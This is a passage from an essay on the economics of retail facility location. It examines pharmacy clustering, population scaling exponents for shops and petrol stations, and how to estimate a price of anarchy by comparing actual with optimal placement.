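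*Cutting care clusters* reports that 75% of community pharmacies in England are within a 10-minute walk of another, and 56% are in clusters of three or more. In urban areas 62% are in such clusters, while 94% of village pharmacies stand alone. These figures suggest duplication but don't measure it, because in an area with more than about 1.8 pharmacies per square kilometre, even a regular hexagonal grid would put each one within half a mile of the next, or about a 10-minute walk. Calculating the waste would require comparing current travel with travel under the best placement of the same number of pharmacies.

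Waterson (1993), in *Retail Pharmacy in Melbourne*, compared actual with optimal pharmacy density, using a model in which government payments determine how many pharmacies the market supports. The model matched actual numbers reasonably well. The study's benchmark covers only the number of pharmacies, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are in the right places.

### Why an exponent near 1 is weak evidence of equilibrium

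Some researchers infer motives directly from exponents. *Optimizing hospital distribution across districts to reduce tuberculosis fatalities*, for example, takes an exponent of 2/3 to mean that facilities minimise costs such as commuting distance, and an exponent of 1 to mean that they maximise profit. But several processes that involve no location game also lead to an exponent near 1.

If a shop needs 2,000 customers to cover its costs, and shops keep opening until no more can survive, the number of shops in each county is proportional to its population, wherever they stand within it. This gives an exponent of 1. A regulator that licensed one pharmacy per 5,000 residents would also produce an exponent of exactly 1, as would a monopoly chain that built branches of equal size, though neither case involves competition over locations.

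Entry rules can also determine the spacing between outlets. The Canberra Times reports that a new pharmacy in Australia must broadly be at least 200 metres from an existing one if it is in a shopping centre, 1.5 kilometres if it is in a suburb and 10 kilometres if it is in a town. Australian pharmacies may therefore be spaced apart only because the law requires it.

Income and rents can shift the exponent in opposite directions. If spending per person rises by 10% each time population density doubles, shops that follow spending will have an exponent of about 1.14. If higher rents mean that a shop needs 10% more customers each time density doubles, the exponent will be about 0.86, the figure for US petrol stations. If both happen, the effects cancel and the exponent is 1.

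Zoning and land supply matter especially for petrol stations. Steins (2003), in *Fewer Corner Gas Stations?*, quotes a newspaper report that discount stores were gaining petrol sales fastest in places with steady growth, "less zoning friction and ample land". Planners in dense cities may leave fewer sites large enough for a forecourt.

Similar exponents appear for things that don't compete for customers. Across whole cities, the lengths of roads and electrical cables often have population exponents between 0.8 and 0.9, the same range as the number of petrol stations, according to *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws*. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum* reports exponents from 0.42 to 0.94 for 18 measures of buildings and transport infrastructure in one-kilometre squares of the United States.

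County studies divide both facilities and people by the county's area, which can also push the fitted exponent towards 1. This problem worried Gastner and Newman. Suppose the number of shops rises with the square root of a county's population. If the logarithms of population and area are independent and have equal variance across counties, the fitted exponent for densities is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

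Clusters within a city are also hard to interpret. In a study of Chinese cities, *Taylor's power law and its decomposition in urban facilities* found that clustering depends on the city and the type of facility. Restaurants cluster the most, which the paper attributes to their complementing one another. If diners like having a choice of restaurants on one street, a benchmark that counts only travel overstates the loss from clustering.

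### Data for estimating a price of anarchy

The ratio of actual to optimal travel can be a price of anarchy only if the actual placement is an equilibrium. To test whether it is, researchers need to know who owns each outlet, which other sites the owner could legally use, and what those sites cost. They also need to know where customers travel from and which outlets they choose, because an owner's gain from moving depends on how many customers would follow. If firms set prices, the estimate of that gain must also account for rivals changing theirs.

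Some of these data exist. Taylor, in *Essays in industrial organization with application to retail gasoline markets*, used prices, sales volumes and locations for every petrol station in the five-county Los Angeles Basin. Jokelainen and colleagues tested for profitable moves in their simulated pharmacy market and found that, with the other pharmacies' locations fixed, only 1.4% of entrants would have preferred a different site. Researchers could apply the same test to real outlets, preferably allowing for the cost of moving.

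If a market passes the test, the next step is to calculate the planner's optimum with the same number of outlets and the same permitted sites. Suppose customers travel 1.4 times the minimum distance. The price of anarchy is then at least 1.4, because the worst equilibrium is at least as bad as the observed one, and the price of stability is at most 1.4. If the planner's placement is only an approximation, the lower bound on the price of anarchy still holds, but the upper bound on the price of stability may not.

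To find the price of anarchy itself, researchers would have to search for worse equilibria that the firms could have reached. Small, isolated towns would be a good place to start, because a computer can check every placement of three or four outlets. With opening dates, researchers could also separate the effect of competition from the effect of a town's history, by comparing the firms with a planner who also had to open facilities one at a time.
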